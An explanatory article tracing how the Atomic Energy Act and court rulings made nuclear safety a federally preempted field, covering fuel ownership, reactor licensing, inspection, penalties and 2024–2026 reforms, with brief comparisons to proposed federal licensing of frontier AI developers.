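# How the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made nuclear safety an exclusively federal field, and how frontier AI bills compare

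## Field preemption and the origins of federal control of atomic energy

The federal government licenses nuclear reactors and the materials that fuel them under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 (42 U.S.C. § 2011 et seq.). The Act contains no clause that overrides state law on nuclear safety, but courts have held since 1971 that states may not regulate the radiation hazards of nuclear plants except under limited powers that Congress has expressly given them. In the leading case, *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court observed that nothing in the Act expressly stops a state from refusing to allow new reactors, but concluded that the federal government had occupied the field of nuclear safety.

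Judges concluded that states could not regulate nuclear safety, although Congress never wrote that exclusion down. How they reached that conclusion matters outside nuclear law too. Members of Congress have proposed bills under which federal bodies would register, evaluate or license the developers of the most capable AI models, and readers of these bills have to ask how they would affect state laws on AI safety.

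### The three kinds of preemption

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land". When a valid federal law displaces a state law, lawyers say that it preempts the state law. *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power* (Heflin, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, describes the three classes of preemption that the Supreme Court recognises. All three depend on what Congress intended, and they differ mainly in where judges look for that intent.

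Express preemption is the simplest kind, because Congress states in the statute that it is displacing state law. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, which governs workplace pensions and benefits, supersedes all state laws that "relate to any employee benefit plan". Judges still have to decide which state laws those words cover, but not whether Congress meant to displace any.

Conflict preemption does not require such a clause. It applies where nobody could obey both the state and federal laws, or where the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Arizona, for example, used to withhold driving licences from uninsured motorists who had not paid for the accidents they caused, until they proved their financial responsibility. Bankruptcy did not release them from that obligation, although under the federal Bankruptcy Act it should have. The U.S. Supreme Court held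 that federal law preempted Arizona's, even though the state's purpose was to deter irresponsible driving, not to collect debts.

Field preemption, the broadest kind of preemption, applies when Congress has taken over a whole subject. A state law on that subject is then invalid even if it contradicts no federal rule. In 1971, a federal appeals court struck down Minnesota's limits on the radioactive waste that nuclear plants could discharge, although an operator could have complied with both the state and federal limits.

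Courts infer that federal law occupies a field when federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves no room for states to add to it, or when the federal interest is so dominant that state law has no place there. If states have traditionally governed the subject, courts presume that federal law does not displace state law unless that was the "clear and manifest purpose" of Congress. The three classes of preemption also overlap. Heflin quotes the Supreme Court's caution that they are not "rigidly distinct" and considers field preemption perhaps the hardest to apply, because a judge who has found a field must still decide where it ends.

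### From mine to waste

In atomic energy, the boundaries of the preempted field tend to follow the stages of the nuclear fuel cycle. Miners dig uranium ore, and a mill extracts the uranium and leaves behind sandy, radioactive tailings. A conversion plant turns the uranium into a gas, and an enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Fabricators make the enriched uranium into fuel rods, which go into a reactor. Most commercial fuel is too weakly enriched for a bomb, but every commercial reactor makes plutonium as it runs, and plutonium separated from used fuel is suitable for a bomb, as the Senate Committee on Government Operations explained in its report *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974). Operators move the intensely radioactive spent fuel into pools of water beside the reactor. The industry built these pools small because for many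 years it assumed that reprocessing plants would take the fuel and recover the usable material. Reprocessing did not develop as expected. By 1983 some 8,000 metric tons of spent fuel had accumulated, according to the U.S. Supreme Court, and the country had no licensed site for the permanent disposal of waste that stays dangerous for thousands of years.

The Act's definitions follow this chain. Uranium and thorium, including their ores, are "source material". Plutonium and enriched uranium are "special nuclear material". The original definition of "byproduct material" covers whatever else becomes radioactive when people make or use special nuclear material. A state ban on mining, a cap on reactor discharges and a refusal to accept spent fuel therefore affect different materials, at stages where Congress has taken different amounts of control.

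### The monopoly of 1946

Federal control of atomic energy began as government ownership. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1946) created the Atomic Energy Commission (the Commission), a five-member civilian body, and made it the exclusive owner of the plants that produced "fissionable material", roughly what the 1954 Act calls special nuclear material. The only exception was for research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. The Commission also owned the material itself. Anyone who already held some lost title to it and received compensation, though the Commission could let them keep possession. Companies could run the government's plants under contract if they accepted frequent inspections and obeyed the Commission's safety and security rules.

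Congress allowed licences for the use of atomic energy, but on terms that made them useless to an electric utility. Except for research and the Commission's own production, no licence could cover an activity that produced fissionable material in the process. A power reactor running on uranium continuously makes plutonium, so this condition effectively ruled out commercial nuclear plants. Before licensing even a permissible use, the Commission had to send a report on it to Congress through the President and then wait ninety days while Congress was in session. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*, Walker (2000), then the historian of the federal nuclear regulator, calls the result "a virtual government monopoly of the technology".

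Secrecy rules closed off much of the remaining room for state regulation. The 1946 statute classed data on making fissionable material, or on using it to generate power, as "restricted data". Contractors and licensees had to agree in writing not to show this data to anyone until the Federal Bureau of Investigation had investigated that person and the Commission had approved. Disclosure with intent to injure the United States could bring the death penalty. A state engineer who wanted to check a reactor's design would have needed federal clearance to see the drawings.

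A miner on private land could dig uranium without a nuclear licence. Holders of source material needed a licence to transfer it only "after removal from its place of deposit in nature", and the Commission could not require reports on ore that had not yet been mined. Congress did reserve the uranium in public lands for the United States, and it let the Commission buy or condemn deposits elsewhere. The distinction between mining ore and handling it afterwards recurs in modern disputes over state power.

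Congress had little reason to address state safety law in 1946, since there was almost no private nuclear activity for states to inspect. It did write one express protection against the states, exempting the Commission's property and activities from state and local taxes.

### Why Congress let private firms in

Eight years later Congress ended the monopoly. By Walker's account, the main reason was officials' fear that the United States would fall behind other countries, not a shortage of electricity. Forecasts in the early 1950s expected nuclear power to become important eventually but showed no immediate need for reactors. Britain was advancing quickly, but officials worried more that the Soviet Union might win what one commissioner, Thomas Murray, called a "nuclear power race", because countries short of energy might then drift towards Moscow. The hydrogen bomb had also made officials eager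 to show that the technology had some constructive use. Private firms told a congressional committee in 1953 that they could make industrial progress only if Congress eased the restrictions on technical data.

When President Dwight Eisenhower signed the bill, he predicted in his *Statement by the President* (1954) that private development would eventually relieve the taxpayer of the "enormous cost" of the commercial side of atomic energy. He also presented the change as fulfilling the policy of 1946, because Congress had declared even then that it wanted to strengthen free competition.

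The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1954) allowed private companies to build, own and operate reactors if the Commission licensed them. In its opening sections, Congress sought both government control over the possession, use and production of atomic energy and special nuclear material, and widespread participation in peaceful uses, as far as defence and public health and safety allowed. It justified the control partly on the ground that the United States was letting others use its property and so had to regulate that use. (Federal title to special nuclear material lasted until 1964, according to the notes to the Code on CustomsMobile.) Congress also found that processing and using nuclear materials affected interstate commerce and needed regulation to protect health and safety, reasons that would hold whoever owned the fuel.

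Congress's silence about state safety law became much harder to interpret once it let private firms own reactors. While the government owned the plants, states had hardly any private conduct to govern. Utilities, however, were in a business that states had supervised in detail for decades. Congress could be read as having admitted companies to a field that stayed federal, or as having turned nuclear plants into private businesses like any others, subject to state health and safety law unless Congress provided otherwise. The U.S. Supreme Court treated safety as a federal matter but left economic questions to the states, which could still decide whether they needed a plant and what its electricity should cost. It wrote that "no role was left for the States" in deciding who might possess, transfer or use nuclear materials.

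The new arrangement gave the Commission three jobs: producing weapons, promoting civilian nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards. Walker judges these "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". Willard Libby, a commissioner, said in 1955 that the great hazard was that unnecessary regulation would kill the new industry at birth. In 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The design was far more complex than water-cooled reactors, which engineers knew better. The Commission's panel of outside safety experts reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public, but the Commission granted a construction permit anyway.

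By 1974 the Senate Committee on Government Operations was citing growing criticism of this "basic conflict" as a reason to break up the agency. The *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (U.S. Congress, 1974) abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, giving its licensing and related regulatory functions to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its weapons work, production plants and research to an Energy Research and Development Administration. According to *Atomic Fission*, a history of the break-up (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), the President signed the act on October 11, 1974, and both agencies began operating on January 19, 1975. The research agency became part of the new Department of Energy in October 1977. For licensing and safety, "the Commission" has meant the NRC since January 1975. The reorganization separated regulation from promotion within the federal government but gave the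 states no share of the regulator's powers.

### Four questions to put to a statute

Congress can occupy a field without saying so, so readers may have to infer preemption from how a statute works. Four questions cover most of the relevant features, and they are easy to answer for the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

1. What does it forbid without federal permission? If Congress bans an activity and then readmits people by licence, a federal body decides whether the activity happens at all. If Congress asks only for a report, people remain free to act and a state has more left to govern. In 1946 private persons could not own fissionable material, or the plants that made it in quantity, and they needed a licence to trade in uranium or to use atomic energy outside research and medicine.

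2. Who sets the safety standard? The case for an occupied field is stronger where a federal body writes binding rules on the same hazard that worries the state, and weaker where companies write their own. The Commission set standards in 1946 to protect health and to reduce the danger of explosions, and it had to take fissionable material back from anyone who failed to observe them.

3. Who inspects and punishes? Congress may write a standard and expect state officials to help enforce it, in which case it can hardly have meant to keep them out altogether. It made no such arrangement in the 1946 statute. The Commission had the power to inspect its licensees and revoke their licences, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation was to investigate all violations.

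4. What does it leave or hand back to the states? A savings clause, which preserves stated kinds of state law, is the obvious place to look, though it can count against the states as well: a list of what they keep may imply that they have lost the rest. Silence is harder to read. In 1946 uranium still in the ground on private land stayed outside the licensing system, and a state that wanted to regulate the mine could at least point to that.

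## Federal ownership and control of nuclear materials

A utility that built a reactor under the 1954 Act owned the reactor but not the fuel inside it. In section 52 (42 U.S.C. § 2072), the U.S. Congress declared that all special nuclear material in the country, "now or hereafter produced", was the property of the United States, and it made the Commission the government's agent for managing it. Congress ended this automatic ownership in 1964. It kept the rule that nobody may hold or transfer such material without federal permission, and rewrote it to cover private owners. Until 1964 the government controlled reactor fuel through both ownership and licensing, and since then it has relied mainly on licensing.

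### What federal title covered

Congress stated in the Act's findings that it adopted section 52 because it considered federal title essential to the common defence and security while the material was in the United States. It made no exception for small quantities, or for material a company produced with its own money in its own plant. A lawful private producer received what the Act calls a "fair price" for producing the material, but never held title to it.

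The Commission could also add a material to the category after finding that it could release substantial quantities of atomic energy and that adding it served the common defence. The President had to agree in writing, and the congressional committee that oversaw the Commission normally had thirty days to consider the decision. The government would then take ownership of the material and compensate its previous owners.

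Congress seems to have foreseen that a company handling federal property might claim to be exempt from other laws. It ruled out that claim for antitrust law by providing that nothing in the Act, "including the provisions which vest title", relieved anyone of the antitrust statutes. It included no similar provision for state safety law.

### Running a reactor on borrowed fuel

The President had to determine in writing, at least once a year, how much special nuclear material the Commission should produce and how much it could distribute. In February 1956, President Eisenhower approved 40,000 kilograms for power and research reactors at home and abroad, according to the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *12th report Atomic Energy Commission*. If applicants asked for more than was available, the Commission had to favour the activities most likely to contribute to basic research, peaceful uses or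 the nation's economic and military strength.

A utility then needed a licence under section 53 (42 U.S.C. § 2073), which let it possess the fuel for a fixed period. The government still owned the material, and the utility had only the rights in it that the licence defined. The utility had to follow the Commission's safety standards, and the Commission could distribute material only on terms that would keep any user from building a weapon. Under the 1954 text, the licensee also had to hold the government harmless for any damage from using or possessing the material.

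Congress required the Commission to charge for the use of fuel in commercial reactors, but made the charge optional for research and development. In setting the charge, the Commission considered its own costs, the energy value of the material and how far the project would advance peaceful uses. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Annual Report to Congress of the Atomic Energy Commission for 1964* (1965) explains that the Commission had licensed every power reactor up to then as a research and development project. The Commission could therefore legally have lent utilities their fuel without charge.

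Because reactors use up part of their fuel, the 1954 Act added a charge to the rent for material that a commercial reactor consumed. A Commission lease in "The World and Japan" Database (1970) shows how such a payment could work. The lease valued the material by multiplying a base charge by the number of units, and it provided for periodic payments for consumption. If the base charge were $10 per gram of uranium-235, for example, an operator who leased 100 kilograms and had 70 left would owe $300,000 for the 30 kilograms consumed, in addition to the rent.

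A utility's reactor also produced plutonium, which became federal property as soon as it formed. To set a fair price for it, the Commission had to consider the plutonium's value for the government's intended use and could also consider the cost of production. A utility's income from plutonium therefore depended partly on the government's plans, which at the time included weapons. The Commission could guarantee its prices for up to seven years.

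The government could also take its fuel back. If the Commission revoked a licence, it could immediately repossess all special nuclear material the licensee held. During a war or national emergency declared by Congress, the Commission could recall fuel even from licensees in good standing, or order a licensed plant to operate, if it judged this necessary for defence. It had to pay for any damage either caused.

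### The end of mandatory title

In March 1963 the Commission sent Congress a bill to end mandatory federal ownership of nuclear materials. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1964) announced three days of hearings for June 1964 on a plan that would first permit private ownership of nuclear fuel and later require it. President Lyndon Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called the old requirement "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". One sign of that growth came the same year, when a New Jersey utility chose a nuclear plant, Oyster Creek, in competition with fossil fuel and without financial help from the Commission.

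Money was probably as important as principle. Lending fuel to a growing number of reactors tied up public funds, and the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the change would save the government from having to invest three or four billion dollars by 1980. Utilities would have to finance the fuel instead, which the Commission expected to add 0.2 to 0.4 mills (thousandths of a dollar) to the cost of a kilowatt-hour for most reactors. A plant of Oyster Creek's planned size, 515,000 kilowatts, would incur roughly $0.9 million to $1.8 million in added costs if it ran at full power all year. The Commission thought that competition and new enrichment services would cancel out the increase during the 1970s.

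In the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act, the U.S. Congress (1964) repealed section 52 and set out a transition of almost nine years:

- On August 26, 1964, private ownership became lawful for anyone with a licence. Federal title lapsed where it rested on section 52 alone. The Commission kept material that it owned on other grounds and could go on leasing it.
- From January 1, 1969, the Commission could enrich privately owned uranium for a fee, a service known as toll enrichment.
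- After December 31, 1970, it could supply its own material to power reactors only by selling it. Its obligation to buy the plutonium that licensed reactors made ended on the same day.
- After June 30, 1973, no power reactor could continue to run on leased fuel. Operators had to buy what they held or return it.

Congress replaced government title with several narrower powers. The Commission could agree to buy back unconsumed fuel it had sold. It could also requisition or condemn special nuclear material inside the United States if it paid just compensation. The 1954 Act had let it acquire such material only abroad, because the government already owned all of it in the United States. Congress also capped the guaranteed price of plutonium at the Commission's estimate of its value as reactor fuel.

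The government's enrichment plants also gave it some power over the new market. Congress told the Commission not to enrich foreign uranium for American reactors, to the extent necessary to maintain a domestic uranium industry. The Commission was due to stop buying uranium from American producers after 1970, and it expected enrichment customers to replace it as buyers.

### The licence after private ownership

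Repealing section 52 alone would have left a gap, because part of the ban on unlicensed possession depended on federal title. The 1954 version of section 57 (42 U.S.C. § 2077) prohibited people from possessing or transferring special nuclear material "which is the property of the United States" without the Commission's authority. A separate prohibition covered transfers in interstate commerce. If Congress had only given up title, a company that kept its own plutonium inside one state could have argued that section 57 no longer applied to it.

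Congress closed that gap in 1964 by dropping the reference to federal property. Under the new section 57, no person may "transfer, deliver, acquire, own, possess", receive title to or import special nuclear material without a licence. A company therefore needs federal permission to own fuel even if it keeps the fuel in someone else's warehouse. Congress also amended section 53 so that the Commission could license ownership as well as possession.

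Under the 1954 text, the Commission could not distribute special nuclear material to anyone in the United States if it found that doing so would be "inimical to the common defense and security". From 1964, section 57 also required it to refuse material, or a licence, if it found an unreasonable risk to public health and safety. Safety had been a condition of every distribution since 1954, but it was now also a ground for refusing a private owner entirely.

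Lyall Johnson, a Commission official, observed in *AEC Regulation of Privately Owned Special Nuclear Material* (1966) that the 1964 law ended mandatory government ownership of the material and also affected how the Commission regulated and distributed it. Congress restated the Atomic Energy Act's purpose as government control of special nuclear material "whether owned by the Government or others". It added that nothing in the new law reduced the Commission's existing authority to regulate materials and facilities for defence, health and safety. It also deleted the finding that had justified regulation on the ground that licensees were using federal property.

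Federal licensing matters more than federal ownership did in judging whether Congress has occupied a field. The fact that an owner can attach conditions to what it lends does not show that nobody else may regulate the borrower. From 1971 on, the courts that found the field occupied did so after Congress had repealed section 52, so they could not simply rely on automatic federal title. A frontier AI bill could likewise require developers to hold a federal licence without claiming federal ownership of their models.

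States need these licences too. The Act defines a "person" to include any state and any political subdivision of one, so a state university with a research reactor has to ask the Commission for its fuel, just as a private company does. This definition covers states as users of nuclear material, but it does not settle whether they may regulate other users.

### Uranium ore and byproduct material

Congress controlled source material, the uranium and thorium from which the fuel cycle starts, by licensing transactions, and never claimed general title to it. Under section 62 (42 U.S.C. § 2092), people need a licence to transfer, receive, take title to, import or export source material, unless the Commission considers the quantity unimportant. The licence can be specific, issued to a named applicant, or general, covering everyone who meets its terms.

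Section 62 applies only after the material's "removal from its place of deposit in nature". Congress carried those words over from the 1946 Act, and the U.S. Supreme Court relied on them in *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), a case about a state ban on uranium mining. A landowner may own a seam of uranium and dig it up without a section 62 licence, because digging is not among the transactions the section lists. The licence requirement begins when the mined ore changes hands.

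In 1954, Congress loosened the federal claim to uranium on public land. Earlier land grants had often reserved the uranium for the United States. The holder of such a grant could now apply for a new one without the reservation, subject to any rights the government had already given to others.

Section 81 (42 U.S.C. § 2111) covers byproduct material, such as the radioactive isotopes that hospitals and factories obtain from reactors. Congress allowed private ownership of this material in 1954, ten years before it did the same for reactor fuel, but people needed the Commission's authorization to make, acquire, own, possess or transfer it. The Commission could sell, lend or lease its own stock, with preference for research and medicine, and its licensees could supply only other licensees. It had to recall material from anyone who failed to observe its safety standards. It could exempt classes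 of material or users if it found no unreasonable risk to security and public safety.

The three sets of rules did not cover all radioactive material. Uranium mill tailings, for example, fell outside the original definition of byproduct material because they do not come from producing or using special nuclear material. Congress later added them to the definition.

### Claims over information and inventions

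Federal control extended to knowledge as well as materials. In 1954 Congress kept the category of Restricted Data, which covers information about atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material for energy. The definition does not depend on who did the work, so engineers at a private utility could create Restricted Data.

Reactor licensees still had to keep such data from people without clearance, but Congress moved routine background checks from the Federal Bureau of Investigation to the Civil Service Commission. The Bureau still investigated people in sensitive posts and cases of doubtful loyalty. Congress also told the Atomic Energy Commission to review its secrets continuously and release whatever it could without undue risk, since companies would struggle to build an industry without access to the data.

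The patent rules were stricter for weapons than for power. Congress barred patents on inventions useful solely in atomic weapons and revoked existing patents of that kind, with compensation. Anyone who invented something useful in producing or using special nuclear material had to either report it to the Commission or apply for a patent within ninety days. If the invention was made under a Commission contract, the law treated the Commission as the inventor, though the Commission could waive its claim.

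Other civilian inventors kept their patents, but the Commission could declare an important patent "affected with the public interest" and license others to use it for a reasonable royalty. No court could stop a licensee from using it. Congress at first limited this power to patents whose owners had applied before September 1, 1959. The Commission was still asking for an extension ten years later, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Omnibus Legislation-1969* (1969).

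### One shipment in 1960 and in 1975

Suppose a fabricator in one state sends enriched uranium fuel to a utility's power reactor in another, first in 1960 and again in late 1975. The table traces the uranium from the mill until the used fuel leaves the reactor. By late 1975 the NRC was issuing the licences, and the Energy Research and Development Administration was running the government's enrichment plants.

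| Step | 1960 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium leaves the mill | The mill owns it and sells it to the Commission. The mill needs authority under section 62. | The mill sells it to the utility. Both need authority under section 62. |
| Enrichment | The Commission enriches its own uranium, and the United States owns the product. | The government enriches the utility's uranium for a fee. The utility owns the product and needs an NRC licence to do so. |
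| Fabrication | The fabricator holds federal property under a section 53 licence. | The fabricator holds the utility's property under a section 53 licence. |
| Shipment across the state line | The United States owns the fuel. Sender and receiver both need the Commission's authority. | The utility owns the fuel. Sender and receiver both need the NRC's authority. |
| Plutonium forms in the reactor | The United States owns it at once and owes the utility a fair price. | The utility owns it, under licence, and has no guaranteed federal buyer. |
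| Used fuel leaves the reactor | The United States owns the uranium and plutonium. Sender and receiver need authority under sections 53 and 81. | The utility owns the uranium and plutonium. Sender and receiver need authority under sections 53 and 81. |

Section 81 appears in the last row because used fuel also contains fission products, the fragments of split atoms, which are byproduct material. Section 52 never gave the United States title to those, so in 1960 one fuel rod could hold both federal property and material that the Act let private parties own. By 1975 an Agreement State, a state that had taken over regulation of certain materials by agreement with the Commission under section 274 (42 U.S.C. § 2021), could also issue some of the licences for source and byproduct material. The federal regulator still licensed fuel in the quantities that a power reactor needs.

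Private ownership changed who financed nuclear fuel, who bore the risk of falling prices and who could sell the plutonium, but it made little difference to the permissions required. If a utility lost its licence in 1975, the NRC could still take the fuel away, but the government would have had to buy or condemn the fuel to own it. A state that wanted to stop a fuel shipment at its border in 1960 faced the United States as both owner and regulator. By 1975 a private company owned the fuel, and the dispute would have been about whether the federal licence left the state any power over the fuel's safety.

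## Licensing, inspection and penalties

Congress gave reactors a licensing system separate from the one for possessing nuclear fuel. A company needs the Commission's permission to start building a reactor, to operate the finished plant and to put anyone at its controls. TerraPower, a reactor developer, received a construction permit in March 2026 for a 345-megawatt plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming, and still needs an operating licence.

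### Commercial and research licences

Under section 101 (42 U.S.C. § 2131), nobody in the United States may make, acquire, possess, use, import or export a "utilization facility" without a licence. The term covers equipment that uses special nuclear material in quantities that matter for defence, or in ways that affect public health and safety. Congress let the Commission decide by rule which equipment qualifies. In 1956 the Commission included every reactor except those meant mainly to make plutonium or uranium-233, which need a licence as "production facilities" instead. Building a reactor without permission is therefore illegal even if it never operates.

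The Commission issues commercial licences under section 103 (42 U.S.C. § 2133) and licences for medical therapy and research under section 104 (42 U.S.C. § 2134). Congress told the Commission to impose only the minimum regulation on research licensees that would let it meet its duties on defence and safety.

For the first sixteen years, utilities used the research route for ordinary power plants. Before issuing a commercial licence, the Commission had to find formally that the type of reactor had "practical value", and it never made that finding for power reactors. The Monticello plant in Minnesota got its construction permit under section 104(b) in June 1967, according to *Northern States Power Company v. the State of Minnesota*, the Eighth Circuit's 1971 ruling on the state's discharge limits. Congress dropped the "practical value" requirement in 1970. Kemmerer will need a section 103 licence,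 which can last up to forty years and is renewable.

### From application to operation

Section 182 (42 U.S.C. § 2232) requires an applicant to describe its finances and technical qualifications, the site, the fuel and the "specific characteristics" of the plant. The technical specifications become part of the licence, so an operator who departs from them violates the licence. TerraPower's application ran to 14,000 pages and followed years of meetings with NRC staff, according to Mondaq's *TerraPower Successfully Navigates The NRC Permitting Process* (2026). The company filed it in March 2024, and the staff finished the technical review in under eighteen months.

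State officials have a small part in licensing. Before licensing a commercial power plant, the Commission must notify whichever agency regulates the plant's rates and services, but Congress did not ask that agency for an opinion on safety. In 1957 Congress created the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside technical experts who review applications and report to the Commission.

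People whom a plant might harm can object under section 189 (42 U.S.C. § 2239), which requires the Commission to grant a hearing to anyone "whose interest may be affected" by a licensing decision. In 1957 Congress also required a hearing on every power reactor licence, even if nobody asked for one, and in 1962 it limited the automatic hearing to construction permits.

The U.S. Supreme Court held in 2025 that only the applicant and those who had successfully intervened in the Commission's proceeding could ask a court to review a licence, as the law firm Spencer Fane explains. Texas and a local landowning company had challenged a licence for a private nuclear waste store. Such challenges go directly to the federal courts of appeals, a rule the Justice Department cited when a court dismissed a suit over the restart of the Palisades plant in Michigan.

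If the application is acceptable, the Commission first grants a construction permit under section 185 (42 U.S.C. § 2235). The commissioners approved Kemmerer's unanimously on March 4, 2026, but stressed that the permit "does not constitute approval of the design", according to Power Magazine's *A Historic First*. TerraPower expects to finish building by February 28, 2031. It must then submit a final safety report on the plant as built, and the NRC must find reasonable assurance that the plant will operate safely.

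This arrangement lets a company spend billions of dollars before the government has decided whether its plant is safe. Labour unions objected to this after the Commission, despite its experts' doubts, allowed the Detroit Edison group to build a breeder reactor on Lake Erie in 1956. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electrical Workers* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the Commission could leave its definitive safety finding until the operating licence. The Court accepted the Commission's assurance that money already spent would not sway that finding.

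Companies can now avoid some of this uncertainty with a combined licence, which covers construction and operation. The Commission created it by rule in 1989, and Congress wrote it into section 185 in 1992. The hearing comes before construction, and the licence lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass. The Commission must confirm that the plant has passed them before it can operate. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia received the first combined licences for new construction in February 2012. Heflin notes that one of them, Unit 3, began operating in July 2023.

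Reactor operators need federal licences too. Section 107 (42 U.S.C. § 2137) requires the Commission to set "uniform conditions" for operators, decide what qualifications they need and suspend those who break the rules. Operators at research and test reactors take a written test every two years and an operating test every year, and must apply to renew their licences every six years, according to NRC material quoted in the State of Texas' *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory Relief and Vacatur* (2025). A state cannot use operators who lack a federal licence, even at its own university's reactor.

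### How safe is safe enough

Section 182 of the Act requires the Commission to find that a plant will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public", but Congress did not say how much risk a reactor may pose. The Act sets no radiation limit for the plant's neighbours and no maximum probability of a meltdown.

Section 161 (42 U.S.C. § 2201) gave the Commission power to write rules on the "design, location, and operation" of nuclear facilities, to protect health and minimise danger to life and property. The Commission's rules cover, for example, cooling systems, containment buildings, distances from towns, emergency plans and security guards. Companies must follow these rules as well as the terms of their own licences.

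In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court said that adequate protection does not mean zero risk. It also held that the NRC may not consider costs when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may do so when it requires safety measures beyond that level. The NRC had published numerical goals in 1986, including that a reactor should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of accidental death that people living near it already face. If accidents of all kinds kill 5 in 10,000 people a year, this goal allows an expected 5 prompt deaths a year from the reactor per 10 million people living nearby.

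A state legislature could reasonably prefer a safety goal ten times stricter than the Commission's. Operators could meet it without violating any federal rule, but the state would be deciding a question that Congress had assigned to the Commission. The Commission's discretion is therefore strong evidence that Congress occupied the field, but a court still could not determine from it whether Congress wanted one national standard or a federal minimum.

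### Inspection after licensing

Section 161 lets the Commission require licensees to keep records, file reports and admit inspectors. Since the late 1970s, the NRC has stationed resident inspectors at power plants. Its rules require operators to give them free office space and the same immediate access to the plant that employees have. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. Inspectors instead visit small research reactors every year if the reactors produce at least two megawatts, and every two years if they produce less.

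Under section 187 (42 U.S.C. § 2237), the Commission can change the conditions of a plant's licence during its forty-year term by issuing new rules. It can also order a licensee to act immediately. In March 1987, for example, it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty.

Section 186 (42 U.S.C. § 2236) lets the Commission revoke a licence for a material false statement, for breaking the rules, or because it has learned something that would have justified refusing the licence. If the region still needs the electricity, the Commission can take possession of the plant under section 188 (42 U.S.C. § 2238) and have it operated, after consulting the state or federal agency that regulates the utility. In cases of extreme importance to defence or public safety, it can enter and operate a plant before following the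 usual procedures. In either case, the government must pay the owner for its use.

### Penalties

In the 1954 Act, Congress relied on criminal penalties and court orders. Section 232 (42 U.S.C. § 2280) lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop or prevent a violation. Sections 222 and 223 (42 U.S.C. §§ 2272–2273) make wilful violations a crime.

Criminal prosecution and licence revocation are poorly suited to ordinary lapses, because prosecutors have to prove wilfulness and revoking a licence may leave a city without electricity. In 1969 Congress therefore added section 234 (42 U.S.C. § 2282), which lets the Commission impose civil penalties itself.

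| Violation | Original maximum | Current maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Wilfully building or running a reactor without a licence (section 222) | 1954: $10,000, five years in prison, or both | $10,000, ten years in prison, or both |
| Wilfully breaking the Commission's safety rules or orders (section 223) | 1954: $5,000, two years in prison, or both | The same |
| Breaking a licence condition or licensing rule, wilfully or not (section 234) | 1969: $5,000 per violation, up to $25,000 in any thirty days | $372,240 per violation, under the NRC's 2025 inflation adjustment |

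Offenders who intend to injure the United States face much harsher penalties. In 1954, section 222 allowed courts to sentence them to death, but Congress later replaced the death penalty with life imprisonment. General federal sentencing law now allows larger criminal fines than these sections specify.

Civil penalties have grown much faster than the table suggests, because each day of a continuing violation counts separately and Congress abolished the cap on total penalties for any thirty-day period in 1980. The maximum penalty for a violation lasting thirty days was $25,000 in 1969 and is about $11.2 million at the 2025 rate.

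Penalties are usually well below the legal maximum. In November 2020 the NRC proposed $903,471 in penalties against the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, over the 2015 restart of a reactor at its Watts Bar plant and inaccurate information it gave the NRC about the restart.

Section 221 of the Act (42 U.S.C. § 2271) reserves court actions for violations to the U.S. Attorney General, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handles administrative enforcement. State officials who find a leaking pipe at a nuclear plant can report it to the NRC, but they cannot prosecute the operator under the Act.

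### What makes the scheme comprehensive

Federal control continues after a reactor shuts down. The operator must have set money aside for dismantling the plant, and NRC rules normally give it sixty years to finish. The operator keeps its licence, and stays subject to inspection, until the NRC agrees that the site is clean enough to release. A separate federal scheme covers liability for accidents.

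A reactor is therefore under federal supervision at every stage. Because the default is a ban, a company still needs a licence even where the Commission's rules have a gap, and the Commission can write conditions into that licence. The Eighth Circuit gave weight to this structure in 1971, observing that Congress had ended the government monopoly but that private companies could enter only by complying with a "comprehensive licensing system".

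However, licensing alone does not prove that Congress occupied a field. A federal agency must also approve a medicine as safe enough before a company can sell it, yet in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the U.S. Supreme Court let a patient sue under state law over the warnings on an approved drug. Congress had long known about such lawsuits and had not overridden them. Whether a licensing statute occupies a field therefore also depends on what Congress understood the states to be doing.

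### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

Congress and the President have recently pushed the NRC to license reactors faster. In the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, Congress told the agency to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would be efficient and would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. Congress also called for special treatment of microreactors, the smallest class, but left the section 101 ban and the adequate protection standard in place.

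President Donald Trump went further in Executive Order 14300 of May 23, 2025. He ordered the NRC to finish a "wholesale revision" of its regulations within eighteen months, a deadline that passed on November 23, 2026. He also ordered an eighteen-month limit on decisions about new reactors and told the agency to reconsider the model behind its radiation limits, which assumes that even tiny doses carry some risk.

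The NRC published the largest piece as a proposal on July 1, 2026. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* counts 17 measures in 553 pages, covering matters from emergency planning and siting to the legal definition of "construction", which determines how much work a company can do before it has a permit. NRC chairman Ho Nieh expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The proposal would also bring the older rules into line with Part 53, a new licensing framework meant to suit any reactor technology. Companies can use Part 53 instead of the two-step route or the combined licence.

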